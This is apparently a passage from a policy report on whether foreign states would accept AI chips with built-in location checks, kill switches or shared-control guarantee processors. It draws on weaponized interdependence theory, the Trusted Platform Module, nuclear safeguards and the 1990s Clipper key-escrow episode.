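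Six companies that track shipments contradicted the chip makers, telling congressional leaders that the Act would make American chip companies more competitive, partly by assuring customers about security, NBC News reported. The tracking companies would sell more of their services if the Act passed, so their forecast deserves about as much suspicion as the chip makers'.

ITI, TechNet, CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy all warn that American companies could lose customers, but none of them estimates how many or offers a way to do so. CSIS does estimate compliance costs, and its main estimate is $2.5–12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The old licence-free limit implies a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so even the top figure equals Nvidia's revenue from selling 500 of them. The financial case against a software-based check must therefore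 rest almost entirely on lost sales, which nobody has estimated. CSIS says that companies worry less about the technical cost than about how buyers would react.

Nvidia's record is a reason to be cautious about its warnings. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smuggling was happening, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Hendrix's transcript shows that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him at the same hearing of spending years raising profits by putting national security at risk. Still, Nvidia talks to foreign buyers constantly and may well know more about their fears than anyone else in the debate. The Act also has critics who don't sell chips. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a note in a New York University law journal, criticises the Act while accepting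 that it may be well-intentioned.

ITI's own evidence suggests that much of the distrust is older than any mandate. ITI reports that some countries want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, that others have moved ahead with banning some of it from government use, and that allies have told technology companies that American vendors need not apply for contracts. This suggests that a new chip mechanism would meet buyers who were already looking for reasons to leave American suppliers.

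### Weaponized interdependence

The deepest objection to built-in mechanisms concerns dependence. The theory behind it comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks concentrate power in whichever states control their centres. They use this to explain how the United States could punish foreign companies that had no presence on its soil. Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, by contrast, had expected these networks to make countries depend on one another, so that none could easily bully the rest.

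They describe a network as a set of nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties that carry money, goods or information. New nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Users prefer a service that others already use, and the central companies learn faster because they see more of the traffic. So a few nodes become hubs, which are hard to leave because a user who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stays. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, mostly in rich countries, especially the United States, and governments later found that they could use the hubs too.

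A state can exploit a hub by collecting the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or by denying others the use of it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange transfers, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could only collect information. Its intelligence agencies drew enormous amounts of data from American technology and telephone companies, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as a state's ability to "exploit its position in an embedded network" for bargaining advantage.

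Kellerman applies the theory to tracked chips, with chip design as the hub. He puts Nvidia's share of that world market at between 70% and 95%. A location check would give Washington a small panopticon, workload attestation would give it a much larger one, and an operating licence or kill switch would give it a chokepoint.

An ordinary chip fits the theory only partly, because its owner doesn't have to go back to Nvidia for every calculation the way a bank goes back to SWIFT for every payment. Washington can block further deliveries, but chips already delivered keep running. A built-in mechanism would change this by keeping the buyer connected to the supplier after the sale. A location check would pass only a little information between them. An expiring licence would force the owner to return to the hub at every renewal, and each additional chip would increase the computing power Washington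 could switch off. This seems to be the critics' best argument, but it applies mostly to licences and kill switches.

Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs, and to start looking for alternatives once a powerful state exploits its position. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains, China appears to have reconsidered its whole reliance on foreign chip makers. Threats can have a similar effect. After Western governments talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia reportedly took an interest in a payment system with no central authority. America's European allies are the most likely to be able to set up credible alternatives, but in 2019 they still gained more from the networks than they lost.

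Supporters of location checks can also point to ZTE, which Washington cut off without any mechanism in the chips. If the use of American power drives buyers away, the broad export limits of recent years may do more damage than location checks would. The checks could even lower the risk of a cut-off for an honest buyer, but only if Washington then narrowed those limits. Foreign officials will also have noticed that the administration wants, as Transformer put it, to "cement global reliance" on American AI infrastructure.

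Farrell and Newman acknowledge that their theory does not predict what any particular state will do. They also point out that oil is hard to weaponize in this way because it has many sellers and no single point of control. AI chips could become more like oil if several countries learned to make good ones. Kellerman likewise concludes that any power Washington gained from tracked chips would fade if China's alternatives to Nvidia succeeded.

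### A buyer that can build

The buyer in the earlier example could choose only among other countries' chips. American chips were worth 100 a year to it and the next best were worth 60, but it would lose 300 if the American ones were cut off. In this version, it can also spend 200 once on a domestic chip programme. Its chips are too poor for everyday use, but they would keep essential services running in an emergency, which would reduce the loss from 300 to 100.

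The programme then saves 200 multiplied by the yearly risk of a cut-off. At a risk of 5%, it saves 10 a year and takes 20 years to pay for itself. At 15%, it saves 30 a year and takes less than seven years. A government that borrows the 200 at 5% also pays 10 a year in interest, which cancels the entire saving at the lower risk.

The seven-year figure assumes that the country would otherwise keep buying American chips. But at a 15% risk, it would prefer the rival's chips, which are worth 60 to it, over the American ones, which are worth 55. Compared with buying the rival's chips, the programme gains the country 25 a year and takes eight years to pay off.

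Building its own chips is much harder for a small economy to justify, because designing a chip and building a factory cost roughly the same for any country. A country with a tenth of the economy would save only 3 a year at the higher risk, so it would need 67 years to recover the cost. Spending the money also doesn't guarantee a result. According to Kellerman, the European Union committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but was estimated to reach only 11.7%.

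A kill switch gives a large state a much better reason to build its own chips than a location check does. With only a location check, a country in a dispute would lose just new deliveries and support, which the earlier example valued at 100. If the programme reduced that loss by the same two-thirds, it would save about 10 a year at a 15% risk and again take 20 years to recover its cost. The fear of losing deliveries gives the state some reason to build its own chips even if the ones it buys have no mechanism.

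Once the country has paid for the programme, it has less to fear from American chips. At a 15% risk, the expected loss falls from 45 to 15, so the American chips are worth 85, which is again more than the rival's 60. The country would now keep buying them at any risk below 40%, compared with about 13% before. A state can therefore accept the chips and build its own at the same time, and having its own can make the American ones safe to buy. Nvidia's sales to that country might look healthy for years, even though the loss Washington could threaten has fallen by two-thirds.

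## The case that acceptance depends on shared control

In the last example, a country made American chips safer to buy by spending 200 to reduce its losses from a cut-off. It could also try to make a cut-off less likely. Suppose the country refuses the chips because there is a 15% risk each year that Washington will want to switch them off. If a second government must also approve a shutdown, and would do so only one time in three, the risk falls to 5% and the country buys. Shared control is appealing for this reason, and it could also let both sides inspect the mechanism. Most of the people who have worked out how it might function are researchers studying treaties between rival powers, and they have given less thought to ordinary sales.

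### The guarantee processor

The most detailed design, called FlexHEG, is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through the guarantee processor, which would record the work and sign summaries of it. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z calculations to a model, the processor could add these up and report only that the total was below an agreed limit. An outsider could check that claim without seeing the model or even the exact total.

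If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would wipe its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely and use it as a kill switch.

In the mildest version, owners use the guarantee processor only to prove things about their work. They can always decline, and other governments must then respond by ordinary means, such as sanctions. In a stronger version, the processor enforces rules, for example by refusing a training run above a certain size. The original idea, from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, was a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, partly because a chip cannot detect malicious intent and partly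 because states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty. The researchers think a version that only verifies, with no forced updates, would come closest to the spirit of the original.

### What each side would have to check

A foreign government would first want to examine the hardware's design. Open-source security chips such as OpenTitan already exist, but publishing a design may not be enough, because reviewers can all miss a subtle weakness. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from rival states justify every design choice to one another, or design the parts together from scratch.

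If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. But two processors would protect a buyer from spying better than from sabotage, because either rival could lock the device by supplying a processor that gives a wrong output on command.

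The finished chips must also match the design. Aarne and Petrie propose putting cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factories that make the guarantee processors. Manufacturing machines might need an inspector's authorisation before they could produce any other design. Inspectors would assign chips at random to testing laboratories and then to customers, so that a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a particular country.

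Inspectors would then test about one finished device in every thousand and take detailed images of its circuits. If a saboteur slips in *n* bad chips and inspectors sample each chip with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, this is about 10% for 100 bad chips, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale sabotage, whereas a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a valuable model.

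Those figures also assume that inspectors would recognise any bad chip they sampled. To save money, Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to image only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten, the chance of finding an alteration visible only in the images would fall from 63% to about 10%. If the agreed design itself were flawed, every chip that matched it would still pass. Checking a scanned chip against its design files is also not yet routine, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the research problems still to solve.

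Cost is a smaller obstacle. The old licence-free limit implies a price of roughly $25,000 per chip, so destroying 1,000 chips out of a million would cost about $25 million, or 0.1% of the batch's value.

### Whose signatures count

Rules and firmware would change, and whoever approves the changes controls the chip. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a few major states hold keys, and the guarantee processor accepts an update only if all of them have signed it. Each update expires after perhaps three months, so owners have to keep up with the latest rules. A majority of the states can extend the current version, so one government can't coerce everyone else by refusing to sign. Requiring unanimity for new rules makes abuse difficult, but it also lets the government least worried about a danger block any response to it.

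Requiring three governments to all sign a buyer's operating licence would be a poor system, because any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If each had an independent 15% chance of refusing in a given year, the buyer's risk of losing its chips would be 39%, compared with 15% if only Washington issued licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of the states could be enough. The buyer would then lose its chips only if all three refused, a risk of about 0.3% under the same assumptions. The true figure would be higher, because allied governments would often refuse together.

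Shared control protects the buyer but also weakens the supplier, because the United States cannot stop the chips at all if the buyer or a close ally holds one of the keys. The United States would have reason to choose signatories that usually agree with it, and the buyer would want at least one that does not. They would have to negotiate the list themselves, since cryptography can only enforce it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the use of several parties' keys to control training runs its lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would manage the keys or what would happen if a signatory didn't respond.

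### Why export controls can do without trust

Aarne and Petrie write that a mechanism enforcing one country's export controls need not be "internationally trustworthy", although openness about what it does would probably still help trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to trust what the chip reports, but the buyer only has to want the chip enough to accept the mechanism. If the buyer stops cooperating, the United States can block further sales.

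Under a treaty, each government limits itself only as long as it believes the other is doing the same. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would depend on reports from chips that the other side owned and might have made. Each would also have to be sure that its own chips revealed only what the two had agreed to share. A mechanism that only Washington could inspect would not give China that assurance. Baker and colleagues add that restraint by one side alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage, so neither could safely take the other's word.

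Even for a treaty, Aarne and Petrie lean towards mechanisms that report but do not enforce. If one side found a way to cheat under a reporting scheme, the other could abandon its own limits as soon as it noticed. If the rules were locked into the chips, the honest side would have to follow them until it worked out how to remove them, and some states might refuse to join because of that risk.

These arguments show that a treaty between rivals needs shared control, but not that buyers will refuse chips without it. Ansari makes the broader claim that designs giving one state the power of enforcement "will be rejected by the international community regardless of their technical merit". But he says his paper does not model who would support or oppose each mechanism, so his prediction has little evidence behind it. It is also about mechanisms that can disable chips, which a location check cannot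 do.

Some researchers hope that export controls will lead to a treaty system. Petrie and colleagues imagine the United States first requiring secure, verifiable hardware in data centres in less trusted countries. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, governments would open the designs to international review and start monitoring the chip factories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on chips' locations, users and uses that could be ready in about a year, and says these could also help to monitor future agreements. The equipment might well carry over to a treaty, but trust would be harder to transfer, because the governments invited to join would first have known the system as a tool of American export policy. They would also be relying on chips from factories that no foreigner had monitored, which Petrie and colleagues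 accept only as a temporary solution.

### The security problems and the wait

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, doubt that the security features in current AI chips are strong enough to verify a treaty. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security hardware of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting and attesting to computations. Chip makers rarely invite outside experts to attack their products before release and often put speed ahead of security. They usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips.

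For these reasons, Baker and colleagues also consider moving the checks out of the AI chip. Separate devices could tap the cables between chips or measure the chips' power use. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could provide more evidence. A wary buyer might prefer an external device because the buyer could examine it without taking apart a GPU and unplug it if relations broke down. The buyer would still have to let outsiders confirm that the device was attached to the right cables.

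Building the mechanism into the chips would also take years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If chip makers started in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari, using older estimates, expects six to eight years or more. He also suggests that by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one, chip manufacturing could be too widely spread for such mechanisms to be imposed. On the slower schedules, shared control might arrive just as buyers gained other suppliers and no longer had to accept it.

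Retrofitting could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They also argue that inspectors with access to data centres can often make up for immature technology. Other treaty designers seem to agree. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include verification built into the chips, and four include kill switches. Like much of this research, the paper covers only technical feasibility and leaves out objections about sovereignty.

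### A view from a buyer country

Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is an exception. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, he argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle to these mechanisms than engineering. He wants regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur to verify chips' reports and handle disputes, and development banks to help pay for trials in health systems and schools. Revoking a licence or slowing a chip remotely would require approval from several parties, and the rules would lapse unless governments renewed them. He warns that without such arrangements, poorer countries would get infrastructure they "can use but cannot govern".

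Gomes's proposal suggests what officials in buyer states might ask for, though he does not speak for Brazil and names no government that has agreed to it. His main argument for joining is that one international standard would be better than a patchwork of national rules. That should appeal to Nvidia, which would otherwise have to satisfy many regulators, but it gives Brazil less reason to want a foreign mechanism in its chips. A regional body would also still depend on the chipmaker. It could check a chip's signature, but unless it could also monitor the factory, it would have to trust the maker about which keys were genuine.

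### The Trusted Platform Module

Governments have already had to decide whether to accept a security chip with a public specification. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip in a computer that stores cryptographic keys and records fingerprints of the software that starts the machine, so that it can produce a signed report of them. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded by American companies, published the specification, which became an international standard in 2009. Anyone could read it, and any capable company could make a TPM.

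China still wanted its own alternative to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Its 1999 rules on commercial encryption required official approval for foreign encryption products, and in 2007 its cryptography authority published a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module, which worked much like the TPM but used Chinese algorithms. Foreign manufacturers often sold computers in China with the TPM disabled or missing. China evidently had no objection to the TPM's function, as long as it controlled the cryptography and could buy from Chinese makers. Some of this was surely industrial policy, which is hard to separate from suspicion of foreign technology. The next version of the standard, TPM 2.0, let makers use various countries' algorithms, including China's, and Chinese companies now make TPMs too.

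Germany's doubts were about control of the computer. In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about American surveillance, *Die Zeit* reported that government experts thought Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 was unsuitable for federal agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security replied that it was not warning the public against Windows 8, and that the combination could make some users safer. But for federal agencies and critical infrastructure, it saw a loss of control over the operating system and hardware, and it feared that a manufacturer's mistake or sabotage could leave computers unusable. The government had already said in 2012 that owners should have full control over such security systems on their devices.

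The TPM therefore shows that publishing a specification does not satisfy every government. The TPM is a weaker test of shared control as a whole, because foreign governments did not monitor the factories or hold a second key, and most of the chips' internal designs stayed secret. Certification did not guarantee security either. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's certified version in 2020.

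China's response also suggests a possible compromise for AI chips. A published design makes the security part easy to copy, and a guarantee processor is much easier to make than a leading GPU. A buyer could insist on adding its own guarantee processor to an American chip, as in the design where each side supplies one. The US government might accept that more readily than a fully Chinese or European alternative, provided the American processor stayed in the chip too.

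### Cameras and seals in nuclear plants

Nuclear safeguards are a more encouraging precedent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations. Between visits, the inspectors leave seals that show whether someone has opened a container and cameras that record whether anyone has moved fuel. The IAEA and the host state agree on the arrangements for each plant in advance. In the European Union, the IAEA shares many instruments with the EU's own nuclear inspectors, and both must be able to confirm that the data are genuine. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants.

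The IAEA's monitoring equipment can report a violation but cannot stop it. In December 2002, North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. In June 2022, Iran took down 27 cameras. Other governments could see that something was wrong, but Ansari points out that the IAEA depends on states' consent and cannot disable their facilities remotely. If chips had only a location check, or a FlexHEG that only verifies, a buyer could likewise stop cooperating and keep using them. With an operating licence, the chips would eventually stop working if the buyer refused to cooperate.

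The nuclear bargain is also less equal than shared control would be. The treaty does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept these inspections, although all five have volunteered some civilian sites. Other states agreed to the inspections partly to get access to civilian nuclear technology and partly to be sure their neighbours were not building bombs. A buyer of AI chips might therefore accept a mechanism that American data centres don't have if it got something comparable in return, but the Chip Security Act promises buyers almost nothing of that kind.

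The treaty also matters because states can appeal to the limits it sets. In 2004, Brazil screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from inspectors' view to protect the design. The two sides eventually agreed on a way to check the nuclear material without fully exposing the machines. A company that objects to an American export condition can complain to Washington or go without the chips, but it has no comparable agreement to appeal to.

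Inspection is probably the hardest of these advantages to reproduce. A plant's staff can see where a camera points, but nobody can look at a GPU and see what all its transistors do. Even inspection may not secure acceptance, since Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks after a centre that Huawei ran under British government oversight had examined the company's equipment for about ten years. Washington could limit a mechanism to reporting and offer buyers something in return years before engineers can build one that a foreign government could fully check.

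## Would a state buy equipment to which another government holds a key? The record of key escrow

A government that buys AI chips before it can fully check them will have to trust keys that someone else holds. In the 1990s the United States tried to sell encryption on similar terms through key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of an encryption key where a government can obtain it. American officials first planned to keep the copies themselves. They later offered to let private companies do it, and sent an envoy abroad to persuade other governments to join. Washington had largely given up by the end of 1997. According to AI Frontiers, critics of location checks on AI chips now compare the checks to key escrow.

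### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a telephone chip that would scramble calls so that eavesdroppers could not understand them but police with a court order could. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, developed the chip and kept its cipher, called Skipjack, secret. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, while the usual commercial cipher of the time used 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so Clipper offered callers good protection against almost everyone except the American government.

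The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress ordered, describes the procedure. The factory gave each chip its own serial number and secret key, which nobody could change afterwards. The government split a copy of the key into two parts and deposited one with the Commerce Department and the other with the Treasury.

When two people started a secure call, their chips agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each chip also sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's own key. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

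Suppose the FBI had a warrant and recorded an encrypted call. Investigators would open the access field with the family key and read the serial number, which identified the half-keys they needed. They would take the number and the warrant to the two departments, collect the two half-keys, combine them, and use the result to unlock the temporary key and decrypt the call. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, points out that they would hear both speakers and could also decrypt every later call from the same phone.

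Neither department could use its half of the key alone, but both belonged to the same government, so the split only slightly resembled shared control. No statute set the rules for releasing keys, and Froomkin notes that the government could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. Foreign users had a further reason to worry, because the NSA told the National Research Council that it could seek escrowed keys for collection against "legitimate foreign intelligence targets", a description that might fit a foreign ministry or a large foreign company.

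Outside experts could do little to reassure them. A few cryptographers with security clearances had examined Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it, but they had limited time, and nobody else could repeat the work. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in Clipper's design.

### Who bought Clipper phones

The administration had no legal power to make Americans use Clipper. It hoped that large government orders would lower the price and make the chip a standard, since anyone who wanted to make secure calls to a government office would need a compatible phone. A government document published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 1993) describes a plan for AT&T to make 9,000 telephone security devices for federal agencies at about $1,000 each, half the price of the secure phones the FBI was then buying.

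By early 1996, AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of these devices, including models without Clipper, according to the National Research Council. AT&T sold four versions, and American government agencies were the main customers for the Clipper-only one. If the total includes all 9,000 planned government units, everyone else had bought at most 6,000 devices of any kind. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. AT&T did not hide the chip, but it did not feature it in its product literature, and customers had to know enough to ask about it.

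Clipper was easier to export than most strong encryption, so foreigners could have bought it. The National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would use it for secure communications, because the US government had announced that it could listen. That prediction is probably right, but the sales figures don't test it well, because Americans did not want the phones either, and they had less reason than foreigners to fear the NSA. The price must also have put off many people who had no strong opinion about escrow.

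The same escrow system did much better when the buyer's own government held the spare keys. The NSA put a related chip in a plug-in computer card called Fortezza. The Defense Department chose the card for a messaging network that it expected to have up to 2 million users, and by 1996 the NSA had asked suppliers for 750,000 cards in a single order. The Pentagon had little to fear from escrow within its own government, but a German ministry using the same card would have had its spare keys held in Washington.

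### Keeping the keys in another country

The administration tried to make escrow more acceptable by changing who held the keys. EPIC's *Key Escrow* lists proposals from 1994 onwards under which companies would build escrow into software and a government-approved "trusted third party" would hold the spare keys. In exchange, the companies could export somewhat stronger encryption than the rules otherwise allowed. Draft criteria from November 1995 required that the software not work until the keys were in escrow, and that it not communicate with products with disabled escrow. The third party could be abroad only if its government had signed a suitable agreement with the United States.

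Froomkin asks why a foreign customer would want a product built to let the US government listen in. One possible answer was that the customer's own government would want to listen too. It might favour escrowed products or ban all others, and then local companies that wanted fairly strong, legal encryption would have to buy the escrowed ones. A foreign government might therefore want key escrow even if none of its citizens did, provided it got access to the keys.

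*The International Scope of Cryptography Policy*, an appendix to the National Research Council's study, considers three ways of dividing the keys. American escrow agents could hold the keys to all escrowed products that American companies sell at home and abroad. Each government could hold the keys for its own people. Or the United States and the buyer's country could both have access to the keys used there. The appendix concludes that any arrangement giving the U.S. government direct access would mostly compromise the other country's sovereignty. A close ally would be unlikely to announce that its citizens and companies "were vulnerable to U.S. spying". In late 1994, senior officials told the study's committee that American custody of all the keys was probably feasible, but a year later the administration seemed to have retreated from this view.

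If each government held its own people's keys, the arrangement would at least be symmetrical. Police forces could ask one another for help, as they already did in other cases. But American intelligence would gain much less, because to read a foreigner's messages it would need help from someone under another country's law, who would then know about it. Shared control of AI chips raises the same conflict.

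Local custody might not have satisfied foreign buyers either. If an American factory generated the keys, a buyer could not rule out that the United States had kept a copy. The problem was worst for hardware with a secret design, such as Clipper. Buyers of AI chips could have the same doubt about the maker's keys.

*International Relations*, a Stanford University student project, describes another possible concession, making chips with a different family key for each foreign market. A foreign government could then have its market's family key without being able to open the access fields of American phones. But chips with different family keys would not recognise each other's access fields, so a phone in Paris could not have made a secure call to one in New York. AI chips would be easier to adapt in this way, because a data centre in Brazil doesn't need to make secure calls to chips in Virginia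 and can use its own set of keys without losing anything.

### The envoy's campaign

In July 1996 the White House proposed a new version of the policy under the name "key recovery". Private companies would hold the spare keys, and users who lost their own could get them back. In October it offered to relax the export limits temporarily for companies that promised to build such products. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. It is unclear how many of them meant to build the products. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA and belonged to the alliance, wrote in the *New York Times* a year later that key recovery was like handing the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives".

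American companies could not sell key recovery worldwide if other governments rejected it. President Clinton therefore made David Aaron, his ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a special envoy for encryption. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, writes common policy guidelines. The US State Department's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996) contains Aaron's instructions. He was to promote a "global key recovery architecture" and win acceptance for timely government access to encrypted material, including across borders. He was also to keep in mind the national interest in strong foreign sales by American encryption companies.

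Aaron was franker about the aim in his talking points for a meeting with British officials. According to the US government's *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*, the United States wanted key recovery to become "the dominant form of technology in the commercial market". It could not order this even at home, so it would rely on market forces. Users would deposit a copy of their key with a private company, in the United States or abroad, that both the American and the host government found acceptable. The Americans hoped the OECD's coming guidelines would recognise a right of lawful access, which they thought would help win over countries such as Japan.

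In January 1997 Aaron told an industry conference in San Francisco that American allies supported lawful access and key recovery (*U.S. Encryption Envoy Seeks Industry Cooperation*, 1997). He had some grounds for saying so. French law already permitted encryption only if the authorities could get the keys, and Britain was consulting on a plan to license trusted third parties and make unlicensed encryption a crime. But David Banisar of EPIC, quoted by Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, later called Britain one of the few countries that had welcomed Aaron and adopted his policy.

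French and British support for key escrow is weak evidence that states will accept equipment to which another government holds a key. France wanted keys for the French authorities, and the British plan would have put British companies in charge of keys under British rules. Both governments accepted a worldwide system in which they would have their own access, but neither was offering to let Washington hold the only copies. Even Britain became less supportive of the system after the Labour Party took office in May 1997.

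Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed the American proposal. According to *EU*, a report by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, some OECD members had privacy laws that barred state agencies from holding the keys, and opinion in Germany was divided. A Danish government committee concluded in April 1997 that regulating encryption was impossible for the time being, partly because criminals would ignore a ban. It still planned to look at voluntary schemes in which businesses could deposit keys that the police could get with a court's permission. Denmark evidently objected more to making escrow compulsory than to escrow itself.

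### What the OECD and the European Commission decided

The OECD adopted its guidelines on 27 March 1997. Statewatch reported that the OECD had rejected the American plan, and Marc Rotenberg of EPIC later remembered an explicit rejection. The text is more cautious. The guidelines (OECD, 1997) give users a right to choose any method of encryption, "subject to applicable law". National policies "may allow lawful access" to keys or decrypted messages, but they must respect the other principles, including privacy, as far as possible. The guidelines add that governments should not read this as advice for or against passing access laws.

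The United States had wanted the OECD to endorse key escrow, but the guidelines only permitted it. France could keep its law, Finland could do without one, and the United States could not claim that its allies had agreed to build a common system. The OECD did suggest that key management systems might help to balance the interests of users and the police. The guidelines did not cover information that needed protection for national security, so they are little evidence of what governments would have used for their own secrets.

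The European Commission was more hostile to key escrow. In a paper of October 1997 it warned that people who feared monitoring through key access "may prefer remaining in the anonymous off-line world", which would hold back online trade. EPIC called the paper a major blow to American policy. The Commission supported the free development of encryption products, and The Register (2000) named Canada, Germany, Ireland and Finland as enthusiastic supporters of this position.

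These objections were mostly about citizens' privacy and the growth of online commerce, and they would have applied to a Finnish escrow agent as well as an American one. The diplomacy of 1996 and 1997 therefore shows that many rich democracies did not want compulsory escrow, but it shows less about how they would have treated a key held by a foreign government, because by then the Americans had stopped asking for sole custody.

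### Why Washington gave up

The best evidence on why the policy ended comes from Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, University of London. They asked 55 people connected with the policy for interviews in 2020 and 2021, and eleven agreed, including former officials of the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA, industry lobbyists, and privacy campaigners. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive factor was the technology industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products with escrow in them.

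Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". His account deserves particular weight because he was central to the policy and had no obvious reason to credit its opponents. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had publicly supported Clipper, also thought industry had played perhaps the largest role. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thought there was no single cause but considered the companies' resistance important. He said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for the United States that they buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that American officials knew nothing about.

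There are several other explanations. Free encryption software, above all a program called PGP, had spread around the world despite the export rules and made escrow easier to avoid. But PGP was very hard to use, and McConnell remembered it as "background noise" in policy discussions. Courts in California and Ohio had ruled parts of the export rules unconstitutional, while a court in Washington had dismissed a similar case. McConnell said the committee's papers for senior officials never treated these cases as relevant. The 1994 flaw cannot have been decisive by itself, because the administration kept pursuing escrow in other forms for three more years.

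Congress passed none of the bills for or against escrow in those years, and the interviewees gave it little weight, although an earlier academic study, from 2003, argued that Congress would have killed the policy if the White House had not. A report by well-known cryptographers in May 1997 did more damage to the policy. It found that a worldwide key recovery system would be costly and would make users less secure. Jim Dempsey, then a privacy campaigner in Washington, said that after this the government could no longer simply ask people to trust its technical judgement.

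One interviewee, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed about industry's role. He thought that the court rulings and public anger over privacy had been decisive, and that industry had not mattered much. Jarvis and Martin doubt that he could see the lobbying from his part of the agency. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, thought that the privacy groups would probably have lost alone but were formidable together with Silicon Valley. His view fits New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, which describes a broad coalition of technical experts, privacy advocates and companies.

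The study relies on interviews with eleven people more than twenty years after the events, which is weak evidence for ranking causes, and two of them had lobbied for the industry. But most of the interviewees, including several who had worked for the government, agree about the foreign-sales argument. The study makes a good case that this argument persuaded Washington.

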